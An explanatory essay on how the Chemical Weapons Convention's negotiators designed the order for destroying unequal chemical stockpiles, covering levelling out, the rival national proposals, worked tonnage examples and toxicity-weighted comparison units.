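# The Chemical Weapons Convention's levelling-out principle for the order of destruction

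## Why the order of destroying unequal stockpiles mattered

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans chemical weapons and obliges every member state that has any to destroy them. It opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. Because large stockpiles take years to destroy and states' stockpiles were very unequal, the treaty contains rules, called the order of destruction, on which weapons a state must destroy by when and in what proportion. The rules are based on the principle of "levelling out", under which stockpiles should become less unequal as destruction proceeds, so that no state is left disarmed next to a neighbour that has barely started.

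### From banning use to banning possession

A chemical weapon injures or kills by poisoning. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies compliance with the treaty and publishes its text, the *Chemical Weapons Convention*. The treaty's definition of a chemical weapon covers toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them, unless a state keeps them for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection, in quantities that fit the purpose. It also covers shells and other devices designed to release the chemicals, even when empty, and equipment designed specifically for use with those devices.

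Kenyon, in *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century*, sorts the chemicals by what they do to the body. Chlorine and phosgene attack the lungs. Mustard gas blisters the skin, the eyes and the lining of the lungs. Nerve agents such as sarin and VX block an enzyme that nerves need to pass signals, and a lethal dose can kill within minutes, while phosgene or mustard may take days. Large-scale use began in April 1915, when German forces released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres. By the end of the First World War, chemicals had caused over a million casualties, up to 100,000 of them fatal.

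Governments responded with the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits the use of poisonous gases and bacteriological weapons in war. States could still develop, produce, stockpile and transfer the weapons, as Bernauer (1990) points out in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide to the negotiations for the UN's disarmament research institute. Some 40 states had also joined with reservations that let them reply in kind to a chemical attack and, in some cases, confined the ban to wars against other parties. Most states therefore read the Protocol as a promise not to use gas first. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) notes in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) that the Protocol also had no mechanism for checking an allegation of use and no sanctions for a proven one.

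So a chemical arsenal was lawful, and its owner had a ready justification for it, namely deterrence. How good was the justification? The major powers built up large stocks during the Second World War and, apart from Japan in China, hardly used them. Kenyon puts this down mainly to fear of retaliation, especially against civilians without protection. Bernauer mentions two other explanations, military doubts about the usefulness of gas and the influence of the Protocol itself, and the historical record doesn't really separate them. But governments acted on the belief in deterrence. NATO, for instance, rejected the idea of a zone free of chemical weapons in Europe because, SIPRI reports, the zone would have undermined its option to retaliate. Then Iraq used mustard and nerve agents to significant effect against Iran between 1983 and 1988. (Kenyon attributes part of that success to Iran's shortage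 of modern protective equipment, which is as much an argument for masks as for having a stockpile of one's own.)

Each party to the Convention undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use chemical weapons, to make military preparations for using them, or to help anyone else do so. The Convention allows no reservations. Within 30 days of becoming bound, a state must declare whether it has chemical weapons and, if so, where they are and in what quantity. A state that has declared chemical weapons is called a possessor state and must destroy all of them, along with the plants that made them, at its own expense.

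### The negotiators and the inspectors

The Conference on Disarmament, a standing body in Geneva, negotiated the treaty. In 1989 it had 40 members, including the five nuclear-weapon states. It made decisions by consensus, so any member could hold up a provision it opposed. Non-members also needed consensus to participate. Bernauer records that in 1989 an Arab country vetoed Israel's request to take part in the chemical weapons committee, and that Iraq could take part only once Iran stopped objecting.

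From 1984 the committee worked on a "rolling text", a joint draft of the convention that it revised each year. Agreed wording appeared without brackets, rival proposals appeared side by side in square brackets, and footnotes recorded objections and reservations. The draft was not binding, but it showed where the talks had stuck, including on the order of destruction. As late as 1989 that whole section was still unwritten, and the committee could attach only a paper of preliminary results.

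Negotiators reached agreement after the 1991 Gulf War, in which coalition troops faced an Iraqi army that had chemical weapons and had recently used them. In January 1992, the Conference on Disarmament instructed its chemical weapons committee to aim for a final agreement that year, according to the Conference's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992). The finished draft went to the United Nations in September, and 130 states signed it at a three-day meeting in Paris the following January.

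The treaty also set up the OPCW, in The Hague, with three organs. The highest is the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member state has one vote. It meets every year and seeks consensus on matters of substance, but decides by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. The Conference elects 41 states to the Executive Council for two-year terms, with seats divided by region and some weight given to large chemical industries. The Council supervises the treaty's operation from day to day. It reviews each possessor state's plan for destruction, takes up any plan that does not fit the agreed order, and is the first to consider doubts about compliance. The Technical Secretariat, under a Director-General, employs the inspectors, who may not take instructions from any government. They check declarations against the weapons in storage and watch the weapons being destroyed.

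### Ten years and two very large stockpiles

The Convention gives possessor states ten years from its entry into force to finish destroying their chemical weapons. The figure dates from talks between the United States and the Soviet Union in the late 1970s. By 1989 some delegations thought that better technology might allow a shorter period, but Bernauer reports that others argued against reopening a basic political compromise.

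Destroying stockpiles quickly was difficult in any case. After the Second World War states had dumped most of their chemical munitions at sea, which was quick. The Convention forbids that, along with burial on land and burning in open pits, and requires an essentially irreversible process in a plant designed for the job. On 1 June 1990 the Los Angeles Times' *Accord Reducing Chemical Arms to Be Signed Today* reported that as little as a thousandth of a gram of nerve agent can kill a person, and that most of the special plants did not exist yet. The United States had eight under construction, and the Soviet Union had built one, near the Volga, but had closed it after local residents protested.

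Stockpiles are usually measured in agent tons. An agent ton is one metric ton of toxic chemical, not counting the shell or container that holds it. Kenyon, using official public statements from late in the negotiations, gives 40,000 agent tons for the Soviet Union and 29,000 for the United States. The Los Angeles Times reported consistent but less precise figures in 1990. It put the American arsenal at 25,000 to 30,000 tons and said the Soviet government publicly admitted only to having less than 50,000, a number that American agencies disputed.

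The newspaper cited a French study that put the smallest militarily significant stockpile at 1,000 tons. This threshold is one government's estimate, and France was arguing for its own position in Geneva. But if the estimate is even roughly right, either superpower could have destroyed nine tenths of its declared chemicals and still had a militarily significant stockpile.

Almost nothing was certain about the other holders. The Los Angeles Times put the number of nations with chemical weapons at about 15, with another five or six trying to develop them. Kenyon mentions claims that up to twenty states outside the East–West confrontation, in the Middle East, North Africa, South Asia and elsewhere, were seriously interested in acquiring a capability. But when Bernauer wrote, only the United States and the Soviet Union had acknowledged having stocks, and there was no reliable information on anyone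 else's. In April 1997, days before the treaty took effect, SIPRI could still name only Russia and the United States as declared possessors. The negotiators had to write a schedule fair to small holders without knowing who they were or what they held.

Suppose two hostile neighbours join the Convention. One destroys its small stockpile in the first few years, while the other, with a large stockpile or a slow programme, still has chemical weapons in year eight. The Convention forbids the first state to make new ones, so for several years it has no chemical deterrent against a neighbour that is still armed. A government that foresees this has a good reason not to join.

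### Four considerations

The Convention lists four things that its order of destruction takes into account. Bernauer found the same four in the preliminary paper of 1989, so they were not a late addition.

Undiminished security is the requirement that joining the convention not make any state less secure at any point in the destruction period. Everyone in Geneva accepted this requirement but interpreted it differently. As Bernauer describes the positions, the United States and the Soviet Union were mainly concerned with each other. France was concerned with both superpowers and with a number of other states alleged to have a chemical capability. Many developing countries, above all in the Middle East, were concerned with their own region. A schedule that satisfied the two superpowers could easily do nothing for a state worried about its neighbour.

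The requirement of undiminished security also covers states without chemical weapons. Under the Geneva Protocol, a state attacked with chemical weapons could still acquire its own to retaliate. It gives up that option when it joins the Convention. In return, the Convention lets it keep gas masks, detectors and other defences, and entitles it to ask for help if it is attacked or threatened with chemical weapons. The order of destruction was therefore not the only support for undiminished security, though it was the one that mattered most to states with arsenals.

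The ban on use is absolute from the first day, so a possessor state may not lawfully fire its remaining shells even in answer to a chemical attack. But an enemy would still have to consider that a desperate government might use the treaty's withdrawal clause or simply break the treaty. The argument about who disarms first therefore makes sense only to the extent that one thinks fear of this restrains anybody.

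The treaty's order of destruction is also meant to build confidence early in the destruction stage. If states could leave all destruction to the final year, each would have to trust the others for most of a decade without evidence that they were serious. Destroying even small quantities at the start, in front of inspectors, provides some of that evidence.

The next consideration, gradual acquisition of experience, by contrast favours a slow start. Hardly anyone had run an industrial-scale plant for destroying nerve agents. According to SIPRI, large-scale American operations began only in 1990, on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, and as of April 1997 practical obstacles had kept Russia from destroying any of its weapons. New plants break down, and operators need time to learn how to run them. A sensible schedule therefore requires little destruction at first and more once the machinery works,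 but this leaves the large holders with most of their weapons through the early years, when mutual trust is lowest.

Finally, the order of destruction has to work whatever a stockpile contains and however its owner chooses to destroy it. According to SIPRI, nerve agents made up about 80 per cent of the Russian arsenal, and the rest included phosgene and the blister agents mustard and lewisite. The United States had sarin, VX and mustard, together with about 700 tons of components for binary weapons, in which two less toxic chemicals mix inside the munition on its way to the target. The US Army preferred to incinerate its agents, while Russia was developing its own two-stage process. Rules that assumed a particular chemical or destruction method would have suited one of these countries but not the other, and would have been useless for holders that had not yet declared their stockpiles.

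Negotiators still have to settle how much each state should destroy each year, and there are two basic ways to do so. Under proportional reduction, every holder destroys the same percentage of its own starting stockpile by a given date. This requires no agreement on a common target and seems even-handed, but the large holder keeps the same proportional lead throughout, and the small holder drops below a militarily useful quantity long before the large one does. The title of France's *Working paper on the maintenance of security balance among all the parties* (1987) reflects this concern.

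Under equal-level reduction, every holder comes down to the same remaining quantity, so larger holders destroy a larger percentage. A state that starts at or below the common level may have nothing to destroy for years. This protects small holders during the dangerous middle period, but it requires the largest powers to go first and trust that the others will follow.

In the drafts of the late 1980s, levelling out meant that stockpiles would reach about the same size before the last weapons were destroyed, which was close to the equal-level rule. The treaty signed in 1993 kept the phrase but did not define it.

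## Deciding whose stockpile comes down first

For most of the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union, which had the most chemical weapons to destroy, left proposals on the order of destruction to others. The 1982 Soviet outline of a convention had no provisions on it. The American draft of 1984 referred to a timetable in its annex, but Bernauer points out that the annex didn't contain one. Most of the proposals came from France, Belgium, China, Mongolia, West Germany and Italy, none of which had acknowledged having any chemical weapons.

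The main proposals all kept to the ten-year limit. They differed in what each state would still have in year three, five or eight, which is easiest to see with an example. Take three imaginary states. One declares 40,000 agent tons, another 30,000 and another 1,000. The two large figures are close to the public ones for the Soviet and American stockpiles, and 1,000 tons is the French estimate of the smallest militarily significant quantity. (The example counts all tons as equal. Several delegations wanted to weight them by toxicity, which would change the numbers but not the argument about who goes first.)

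### A ninth a year

Under the rolling text, destruction starts within twelve months of the convention's entry into force and runs for nine annual periods. In each period, every possessor state destroys at least one ninth of its stockpile. Suppose all three states spend the whole first year preparing and then destroy only the minimum. At the end of year two, they have about 35,556, 26,667 and 889 tons left. At the end of year five, with four ninths gone, they have about 22,222, 16,667 and 556 tons.

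Measured in tons, this levels out the stockpiles to some extent, because the gap between the largest and the smallest has narrowed from 39,000 tons to about 21,667. But the largest holder still has 40 times as much as the smallest, the same ratio as at the start.

Any proportional reduction narrows the gap between two stockpiles but leaves their ratio unchanged, whatever the percentages and dates. If two states start with A and B tons and each has destroyed the same fraction p, they have (1 − p)A and (1 − p)B left. The gap is (1 − p)(A − B), which shrinks as p grows. The factor (1 − p) cancels in the ratio, which stays at A/B until both states reach zero.

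Which of the two matters more depends on what the small state fears. If it worries about how much gas could land on its cities, 22,222 tons is better than 40,000, though hardly reassuring. If it relies on its own stockpile to deter an attack, it matters more when each side drops below a useful quantity, which the French estimate puts at 1,000 tons. The 1,000-ton state does so as soon as it destroys anything, at the start of year two. The 40,000-ton state still has 4,444 tons at the end of year nine and drops below 1,000 only in the last three months of year ten, so by that estimate it is the only one of the two with a usable arsenal for almost nine years.

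France overstated this objection as it applies to the ninths rule. According to Bernauer, France argued that linear destruction would soon leave small holders with no chemical weapons. That would be true if every state had to destroy the same number of tons each year. At 4,444 tons a year, the rate the largest holder needs to finish on time, the 1,000-ton state would be done in under three months. Under the ninths rule, it keeps some weapons until year ten. But the 111 tons it has in year nine would not deter anybody, so a weaker form of the objection is still valid.

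The rule had real advantages all the same. Every holder starts destroying weapons early, in front of inspectors, and nobody has to agree on which states count as large or what level they should all come down to. The largest holder can build plants for a steady 4,444 tons a year and run them at that rate to the end. The rule also treats everyone alike, which fitted the considerations that delegations had already accepted. In April 1988 the Conference on Disarmament (1988) issued a corrected paragraph under which the order of destruction had to work irrespective of the "composition or size" of the stockpiles. (Bernauer's summary of the 1989 paper mentions composition but not size.)

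The committee also hoped that destroying stockpiles by ninths would level them out. Delegations discussed adding a table of "maximum allowed quantities", which would cap what a state could still have at the end of each year. Bernauer writes that the ninths would bring stockpiles level relatively late, and that a few delegations, notably France, criticised them for this. In fact, a rule of exactly one ninth a year would keep unequal stockpiles unequal until they reached zero. Only the table could level them sooner, and by the end of 1989 nobody had filled it in.

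Even a completed table might not have levelled the stockpiles. If it allowed each state 1,000 tons at the end of year eight, the 40,000-ton state would have to destroy 39,000 tons in seven years, or about 5,571 a year instead of 4,444. The 1,000-ton state, still destroying a ninth of its original stockpile every year, would be down to 222 tons. Stockpiles become level only if large holders face a ceiling and small holders are also allowed to delay destruction.

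Mongolia proposed much the same scheme in January 1988, with levelling out within each category of weapons. By Bernauer's account, every holder would destroy a ninth of its stockpile each year, and all would have approximately equal quantities after eight or nine years. In the example, however, they would have 8,889, 6,667 and 222 tons after year eight, and 4,444, 3,333 and 111 after year nine, so the largest stockpile would still be about 40 times the smallest.

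Belgium's *Order of elimination of chemical weapons stocks* (1986) proposed a simpler scheme. Each state would destroy a minimum quantity in each phase, calculated by dividing its total by the number of phases, so that all holders would destroy the same proportion of their stocks. Bernauer found no mention of levelling out in it. But Belgium accepted that small holders might need permission to wait until the final phase, and this concession does more to even out the stockpiles than the rest of the plan. If the 1,000-ton state destroys nothing until the end of year eight, it then has 1,000 tons against the largest holder's 8,889, and the ratio has fallen from 40 to about 9.

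The Soviet Union came to accept levelling out in 1987, on condition that it happened by year nine, the penultimate year, and left the parties equally secure, particularly the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. France thought year nine was too late. The United States and the Soviet Union later settled on year eight. From 1988 the principle had wide support in Geneva, but there was still no agreement on a date or a level.

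### The most dangerous agents first

China, France, Mexico and Argentina each suggested at some point that states should destroy their most harmful weapons first. Nerve agents would go first, perhaps with binary weapons, and the least harmful chemicals last. If the treaty then collapsed or a war broke out partway through destruction, the weapons still in storage would be the less deadly ones.

Stockpiles differ in content as well as size, which complicates the order of destruction. Suppose that 80 per cent of the 40,000-ton state's stockpile is nerve agents, about the same share as in the Russian arsenal, and that the 1,000-ton state has only nerve agents. If both destroy all their nerve agents by year five, the small state will have no chemical weapons left, while the large one will still have 8,000 tons of mustard and other agents, eight times what France considered militarily significant.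 A small state might well have only nerve agents, since a government that can afford only a few weapons has reason to choose potent ones.

According to Bernauer, delegations concluded that a rule basing the order of destruction on danger would also need to require proportional destruction in phases, so that no state lost its entire arsenal at the start. The Chinese and French papers combined both approaches.

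The draft kept only the idea's division into categories, and it set the deadlines in almost the reverse order. The preliminary paper gave states until the end of year five to destroy Category 2, weapons based on chemicals outside Schedule 1, and Category 3, the empty munitions and equipment. They had until year ten to destroy Category 1, which included the nerve agents. This was probably because the two large stockpiles consisted mostly of Category 1 weapons, which would take years to destroy under any rule.

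### Stages that nobody could enter alone

A small state may worry less about the timetable than about what happens if others don't keep to it. France's 1985 working paper *Chemical weapons* addressed this concern. It divided the destruction period into a preparation phase and three stages, and used categories of weapons to set the order of destruction. No stage could begin until every state concerned had finished the one before.

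The large holders would reach parity by the end of year five, about halfway through. States destroying munitions could keep a militarily significant stockpile until year eight and would destroy it in the last two years. In the example, the states with 40,000 and 30,000 tons would come down to a common level by year five, while the state with 1,000 tons could keep its stockpile until year eight.

With these gates, a state that keeps its promises can never disarm more than one stage ahead of a state that doesn't. A list of dates is a much weaker guarantee, because it still binds the punctual states after another state has missed a deadline.

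The drawback is that the slowest state sets the pace for everyone. A government that wanted to keep its weapons would only need to fall short in stage one, and the treaty would then prevent all its rivals from moving to the next stage. An unintended failure would have the same effect, so the closed Soviet plant near the Volga could have held up the working American one in the Pacific. Gates are also hard to combine with a ten-year limit. If the first stage takes eight years, either the limit has to be extended or the states have to rush through the remaining stages together, in which case the gates no longer protect anyone.

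### Letting the largest holders go first

In *The order of destruction of chemical weapons* (1988), the Federal Republic of Germany and Italy called undiminished security "the basic yardstick" for judging any proposal. Their plan, document CD/822, divided the ten-year destruction period in half. In the first five years, only states with large stockpiles would destroy weapons, until they all had the same quantity left. In the second five, all possessor states would destroy their remaining weapons in five equal steps.

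Each large holder would calculate its annual reduction in the first half as follows:

X = (A1 − A2) / 5

X is the amount to destroy each year. A1 is the state's total declared stockpile, and A2 is the residue, the tonnage that every large holder is to have left when the first half ends. The 5 is the number of years allowed to reach the residue. West Germany and Italy did not specify the residue, so any figure for it is an assumption.

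With a residue of 1,000 tons, the 40,000-ton state destroys (40,000 − 1,000) / 5 = 7,800 tons a year, and the 30,000-ton state destroys (30,000 − 1,000) / 5 = 5,800 tons a year. The 1,000-ton state destroys nothing during this time. At the end of year five, all three have 1,000 tons, and from then on each destroys 200 tons a year. The table compares this with the ninths rule, assuming that the large holders start at once under the West German–Italian plan and that every state waits a year under the ninths rule.

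| End of year | Tons left under the ninths rule | Tons left under the West German–Italian plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 / 30,000 / 1,000 | 32,200 / 24,200 / 1,000 |
| 2 | 35,556 / 26,667 / 889 | 24,400 / 18,400 / 1,000 |
| 3 | 31,111 / 23,333 / 778 | 16,600 / 12,600 / 1,000 |
| 4 | 26,667 / 20,000 / 667 | 8,800 / 6,800 / 1,000 |
| 5 | 22,222 / 16,667 / 556 | 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 |
| 8 | 8,889 / 6,667 / 222 | 400 / 400 / 400 |
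| 10 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

This makes a very large difference to the small state, which gives up nothing before year five and from then on never lacks a usable arsenal while a neighbour has one. The gap between the two large holders closes by 2,000 tons a year, so neither has to make a sudden sacrifice.

The plan let a small holder keep its 1,000 tons for five years, but it ruled out further production and secret stocks, both of which France was asking for at the time. Production of chemical weapons would stop as soon as the convention entered into force, and inspectors would have systematic access to every storage site and production plant.

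But the burden would fall on the large holders. The 40,000-ton state would have to destroy 97.5 per cent of its stockpile in five years, at 7,800 tons a year. It would then need to destroy only 200 tons a year, in plants built for almost 40 times as much. The heaviest work would also come at the start, which is hard to reconcile with gradual acquisition of experience. The United States already had a law requiring it to destroy about 90 per cent of its older weapons by 1997, so a fast start may have looked feasible in Washington, but Bernauer notes that the Soviet Union didn't have the plants for it.

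The start date caused a smaller problem. Large holders could take up to a year to begin, but the five-year period ran from entry into force. A state that used the whole year would have to do five years' worth of destruction in four, which for the largest holder in the example means 9,750 tons a year.

The two numbers left blank could also have caused trouble. One was the residue, and the other was the threshold above which a state counted as a large holder. If the threshold were 5,000 tons and the residue 1,000, a state with 4,000 tons would destroy nothing for five years and then have four times as much as either superpower. The two numbers have to be the same to avoid this. Even if both were 1,000 tons, a state that started with 500 would have only half as much as the others at the end of year five, and it would keep that disadvantage to the end because the second half is an ordinary proportional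 reduction.

The superpowers would also have had to trust the smaller states to begin in year six. West Germany and Italy did plan a special session of all the parties after year five to review the results and the experience with verification. Bernauer adds that this session could not change the timing, extend the transitional period or set a different course. That would have stopped a small holder from using the review to get out of its obligations, but it would also have stopped the superpowers from slowing down if a small holder failed to start. Neither superpower supported the plan.

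### France's security stock

None of these plans helped a state that had no chemical weapons to begin with. A fourth state in the example, with zero tons, would be as exposed under the West German–Italian plan as under the ninths rule until the large holders had reduced their stockpiles. France argued that such a state should be free to arm itself.

France set out the idea in June 1987 in its *Working paper on the maintenance of security balance* (1987). It assumed that something would go wrong during the ten-year destruction period and that the timetable might slip or even break down. Bernauer reports that France first considered two other remedies. The United States and the Soviet Union could sign a separate agreement and cut their stockpiles before the convention took effect for anyone else, or they could do most of their destruction in the first five years, as West Germany and Italy later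 proposed. France thought neither was likely to be agreed.

So it proposed that any party could hold a security stock of 1,000 to 2,000 agent tons until the end of year eight. A state without chemical weapons could produce or acquire a stock, before or after joining, using a single plant under international verification. Each stock would contain only one type of weapon, which would make stocks easier to compare and check. All parties would destroy their security stocks in years nine and ten.

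France also wanted the stocks to stay hidden. A state could keep its weapons at up to five undeclared locations, listed in a sealed envelope that inspectors could open only if they needed to visit the sites, for instance because someone suspected that the stock was larger than the rules allowed. The secrecy was meant to protect the weapons from a first strike, since 1,000 tons in five known places would be a poor deterrent. France had also argued earlier that if states had to reveal all their storage sites shortly after joining, some might "forget" the ones in high-security areas.

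Pierre Morel, the French ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, defended the security stock in public. At a UN forum in October 1987, he warned that unequal stockpiles could leave "the biggest possessor in a central position" during the transition (Torok, *Preventing Chemical Warfare*, 1988). He gave a longer defence in Geneva in March 1988, printed in the Conference's *Final Record of the Four Hundred and Forty-Ninth Plenary Meeting* (1988).

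He started from the view that levelling out, at least in its form at the time, solved only part of the problem, because it came at the end of the transition and applied only to states that had joined. In the example, the 1,000-ton state could stay outside the West German–Italian plan, keep its weapons and join in year eight. It would then have at least 1,000 tons when the others were down to 400, and it would have been free to build more in the meantime.

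Morel also said it would not be acceptable for one country to have "a virtual chemical monopoly" in Europe on the day the convention entered into force. He admitted that the existing situation was not very far from that. But the other European states could still build up a chemical defence if they judged it necessary, and the convention would end this freedom immediately, years before it removed the threat. France wanted the convention to reduce the freedom and the threat at the same pace.

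Both arguments have some force, and a schedule that binds only members can't easily answer the one about outsiders. But the security stock would only have postponed that problem. A country that stayed outside the convention would face neighbours with 1,000 or 2,000 tons each in year eight and none by year eleven.

Most other delegations opposed the proposal. Bernauer cites statements by the Soviet Union, Poland and Pakistan, and gives the main objections, which were that it would legalise a build-up of chemical weapons, help them spread, complicate the verification talks and go against the spirit of the negotiations. It also broke with a long-standing consensus in the rolling text that all production would end once the convention was in force.

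The 1,000-ton state could have doubled its arsenal under the treaty. If twenty states had each acquired the full 2,000 tons, they would have had 40,000 tons between them, as much as the largest stockpile in the example.

Morel replied that France wanted to prevent proliferation. He argued that a convention that did not address the dangers of the transition would give would-be possessors an excellent excuse to stay out. A state that wanted a security stock would have to declare this openly and accept permanent inspection, which was a real burden and would deprive hesitant states of a convenient loophole. This might have worked on a government already leaning towards chemical weapons, but the proposal also made it respectable for other governments to acquire them, and gave them a reason to do so if a neighbour did.

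The objection about verification was harder to answer. Under a complete ban, even one filled chemical shell at an undeclared site is a violation, but if states could keep security stocks, that shell might be legal. Inspectors would have to open the envelope, visit up to five sites and add up the contents to establish whether anyone had broken the rules, and by then the locations would no longer be secret. A state with a lawful hidden stock would therefore have good reason to resist an inspection that could clear it.

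France's own plans did not help its case. Its defence programme for 1987 to 1992 included a chemical warfare capability, and its foreign minister told the Conference in February 1987 that France did not rule out acquiring a limited capability as a deterrent. Some observers took the proposal as confirmation that France had chemical weapons or meant to produce them. Bernauer does not settle whether France had any.

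France persisted at first, submitting amendments on security stocks in April 1988, nine days after the West German–Italian paper. But in September President Mitterrand withdrew the proposal in a speech to the UN General Assembly. He said that France had no chemical weapons and would give up any possibility of producing them as soon as the convention entered into force. He also accepted international verification of all stockpiles and production plants before their destruction. Bernauer attributes the change to the overwhelmingly negative reaction and to a review of French policy.

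The withdrawal had limits. France promised to give up production only from the day the convention took effect, and the draft allowed it to produce weapons until then. Mitterrand later said that France would not deprive itself of any type of weapon that other powers held, if it had the means to make it. France also continued to oppose the early declaration of storage sites, which would be an odd concern for a state with no chemical weapons unless it was considering acquiring some.

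In October 1989 the press reported that the United States was considering whether to allow weapons production after the convention entered into force, an idea France had also raised. Washington offered to drop the idea if Moscow accepted the American plan for destroying the two large stockpiles.

By then France had joined the majority in seeking undiminished security through a combination of a balanced order of destruction, inspections that would give early warning of a serious violation, and help for any state attacked with chemical weapons. It had not said whether it still wanted the sealed envelopes, or whether it could accept levelling out after year eight. At the end of 1989, Bernauer had the impression that France was waiting to see a detailed plan from the United States and the Soviet Union.

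## Choosing a unit for comparing unlike chemical weapons

A requirement to destroy half of a stockpile is ambiguous until negotiators choose a unit for measuring it. Nerve agents kill at much smaller doses than mustard, so a ton of nerve agent threatens far more people. If a state with both may measure its stockpile in tons, it can destroy half by starting with the mustard and keep most of its killing power.

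The military value of a chemical agent also depends on its container. American 155-millimetre artillery shells held mustard, sarin or VX, and troops could fire them as they were, whereas agent in a bulk tank has to go through a filling plant first. Bernauer notes that the draft convention treated filling plants as production plants, which states would have to close and destroy. Agent in tanks would therefore lose much of its military use early on, unless its owner had hidden a filling line. Munitions also differ in range, so a ton of sarin in missile warheads can threaten a city that a ton in artillery shells can't reach. In August 1987 the Soviet Union invited the Geneva negotiators to its military facility at Shikhany, and the Conference on Disarmament record of the visit lists artillery munitions, warheads for tactical missiles, air-launched munitions and agents for close combat.

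### Weighting chemicals by toxicity

A chemical's deadliness is usually measured by its median lethal dose, the amount that kills half of those exposed. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, express doses of liquid in milligrams per kilogram of body weight and exposures to vapour as concentration multiplied by time. Ten minutes in air containing 200 milligrams per cubic metre, for example, is an exposure of 2,000 milligram-minutes per cubic metre. The Conference on Disarmament's February 1989 draft used that figure as the upper limit on the median lethal dose of an inhaled "super-toxic lethal" chemical. A footnote allowed for slight changes to the limits so that sulphur mustard would fall within this class.

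In a working paper that followed its *Destruction of chemical weapons* (1985), the Chinese delegation proposed a unit called the "stockpile equivalent", the weight of a chemical multiplied by its "toxicity intensity". Bernauer equates toxicity intensity with the median lethal dose. But a deadlier chemical has a lower lethal dose, so the formula makes sense only if the multiplier is the inverse of the dose or something similar. Under the proposal, the result was then converted back into the actual tons each state would destroy in each phase.

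Belgium used the same approach for lethal chemicals in 1986 but chose mustard gas as the yardstick. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

M = W × (Dm / D)

M is the chemical's mustard-equivalent weight, W is its actual weight, D is its median lethal dose and Dm is the median lethal dose of mustard.

A hypothetical state holds 4,000 agent tons of nerve agent and 6,000 of mustard. This example uses invented median lethal exposures of 2,000 milligram-minutes per cubic metre for mustard, a figure borrowed from the draft's threshold, and 200 for the nerve agent, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Each ton of nerve agent then counts as ten tons of mustard, and the whole stockpile comes to 40,000 + 6,000 = 46,000 tons of mustard equivalent. Nerve agent makes up 87 per cent of that total, compared with 40 per cent of the stockpile by weight. China's unit would give a different total but the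 same 87 per cent.

If Belgium's equal phases were nine annual periods, this state would have to destroy about 5,111 tons of mustard equivalent a year. That could be either 511 tons of nerve agent or 5,111 tons of mustard.

Suppose the state must destroy half of its stockpile by a given date. The table shows what it could keep under each unit, depending on which chemical it destroys first.

| Unit and choice | Tons destroyed | Nerve agent left (tons) | Mustard left (tons) | Mustard equivalent left |
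|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weight, mustard first | 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 89% |
| Plain weight, nerve agent first | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 11% |
| Mustard equivalent, mustard first | 7,700 | 2,300 | 0 | 50% |
| Mustard equivalent, nerve agent first | 2,300 | 1,700 | 6,000 | 50% |

If destruction is measured by weight alone, the state can be halfway through its programme with anywhere from 11 to 89 per cent of its original killing power, depending on which agents it chooses to destroy first. A government that wants to keep as much of that power as possible will destroy its mustard first and its nerve agent last.

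Under the weighted unit, a state that destroys mustard first must process 7,700 tons to meet the target, against 2,300 tons if it starts with nerve agent. If a ton of either costs about the same to destroy, a state short of plant capacity will start with nerve agent and destroy its mustard last. The unit alone would thus have given states an incentive to destroy their most dangerous weapons first, which China and France wanted anyway.

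### The trouble with a lethal dose

Chemical weapons injure many more people than they kill, as the First World War showed, so a unit based only on deaths leaves out much of the harm they do. To account for injuries, Spain's proposal for "quantities of equivalent risk" also used the median incapacitating dose, the amount that disables half of those exposed. Bernauer reports that the Spanish paper included two worked examples and a general version of the method.

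Using a single unit for lethal and merely harmful chemicals requires deciding how many disabled soldiers equal one dead one. Belgium avoided this decision by counting the two kinds separately throughout the destruction period. The 1989 draft kept the Chinese and Belgian units as an option in brackets, under which states would calculate the yearly ninth "in measure of stockpile equivalent and/or equivalent mustard weight". A footnote recorded that the comparison of lethal with harmful chemicals was still unresolved.

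Even lethal chemicals are hard to compare with each other. The draft set separate toxicity limits for injection under the skin and for inhalation, and a chemical may rank differently on the two. Delegations had to work out standard animal tests for each. Vapour is a further problem because, as the National Academies point out, the product of concentration and exposure time that causes a given effect isn't necessarily constant. Half the concentration for twice as long may do more harm or less.

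Military value also depends on how long a chemical stays on the ground, whether a missile can carry it and whether the enemy has good masks, none of which a lethal dose measures. In December 1987 the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, described the military utility of chemical weapons in modern warfare as uncertain and debated. A toxicity-weighted unit would have measured one component of military value fairly well, but delegations could easily have mistaken it for a measure of the whole.

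States also had a stake in how the chemicals were weighted. Suppose one state has 1,000 tons of nerve agent and a rival has 10,000 tons of mustard. If each only has to destroy the same percentage of its own stockpile, the weighting makes no difference, because it cancels out when a stockpile contains only one chemical. But under equal-level reduction, the weighting determines which state goes first. If one ton of nerve agent counts as ten tons of mustard, the two stockpiles are equal. At twenty to one, the state with nerve agent has twice as much as its rival, and at five to one it has half as much. By plain weight it has a tenth. Each government would have had good reason to send toxicologists to Geneva to argue for the ratio that suited it.

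### Sorting first, then weighing

Mongolia's delegation thought equivalence factors would be complicated and difficult to implement, so it proposed dividing stockpiles into categories of similar effectiveness and comparing them by plain weight within each category. According to Bernauer, the categories depended on how toxic the chemical was and how full the munitions were. Chemicals in munitions, chemicals in other devices, bulk chemicals, empty munitions and empty devices would each form a separate group, with subcategories for binary weapons. Empty munitions and devices would count as a number of "standard metric tons" of chemical. The parties could correct the classification after seeing each other's declarations.

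Under this scheme, negotiators use toxicity only once, to sort the weapons into categories. They don't have to decide whether a ton of nerve agent is equivalent to ten tons of mustard or twenty. But the scheme is fair only if the weapons within each category are similar.

The Convention adopted in 1992 has three categories, carried over from the 1989 paper: weapons based on Schedule 1 chemicals (Category 1), weapons based on other chemicals (Category 2), and empty munitions and equipment (Category 3). The OPCW's published text also gives comparison factors, the units in which states measure what they have destroyed. The factor for Category 2 is the weight of the chemicals. In Category 3, it is nominal fill volume in cubic metres for unfilled munitions and devices, and the number of items for equipment.

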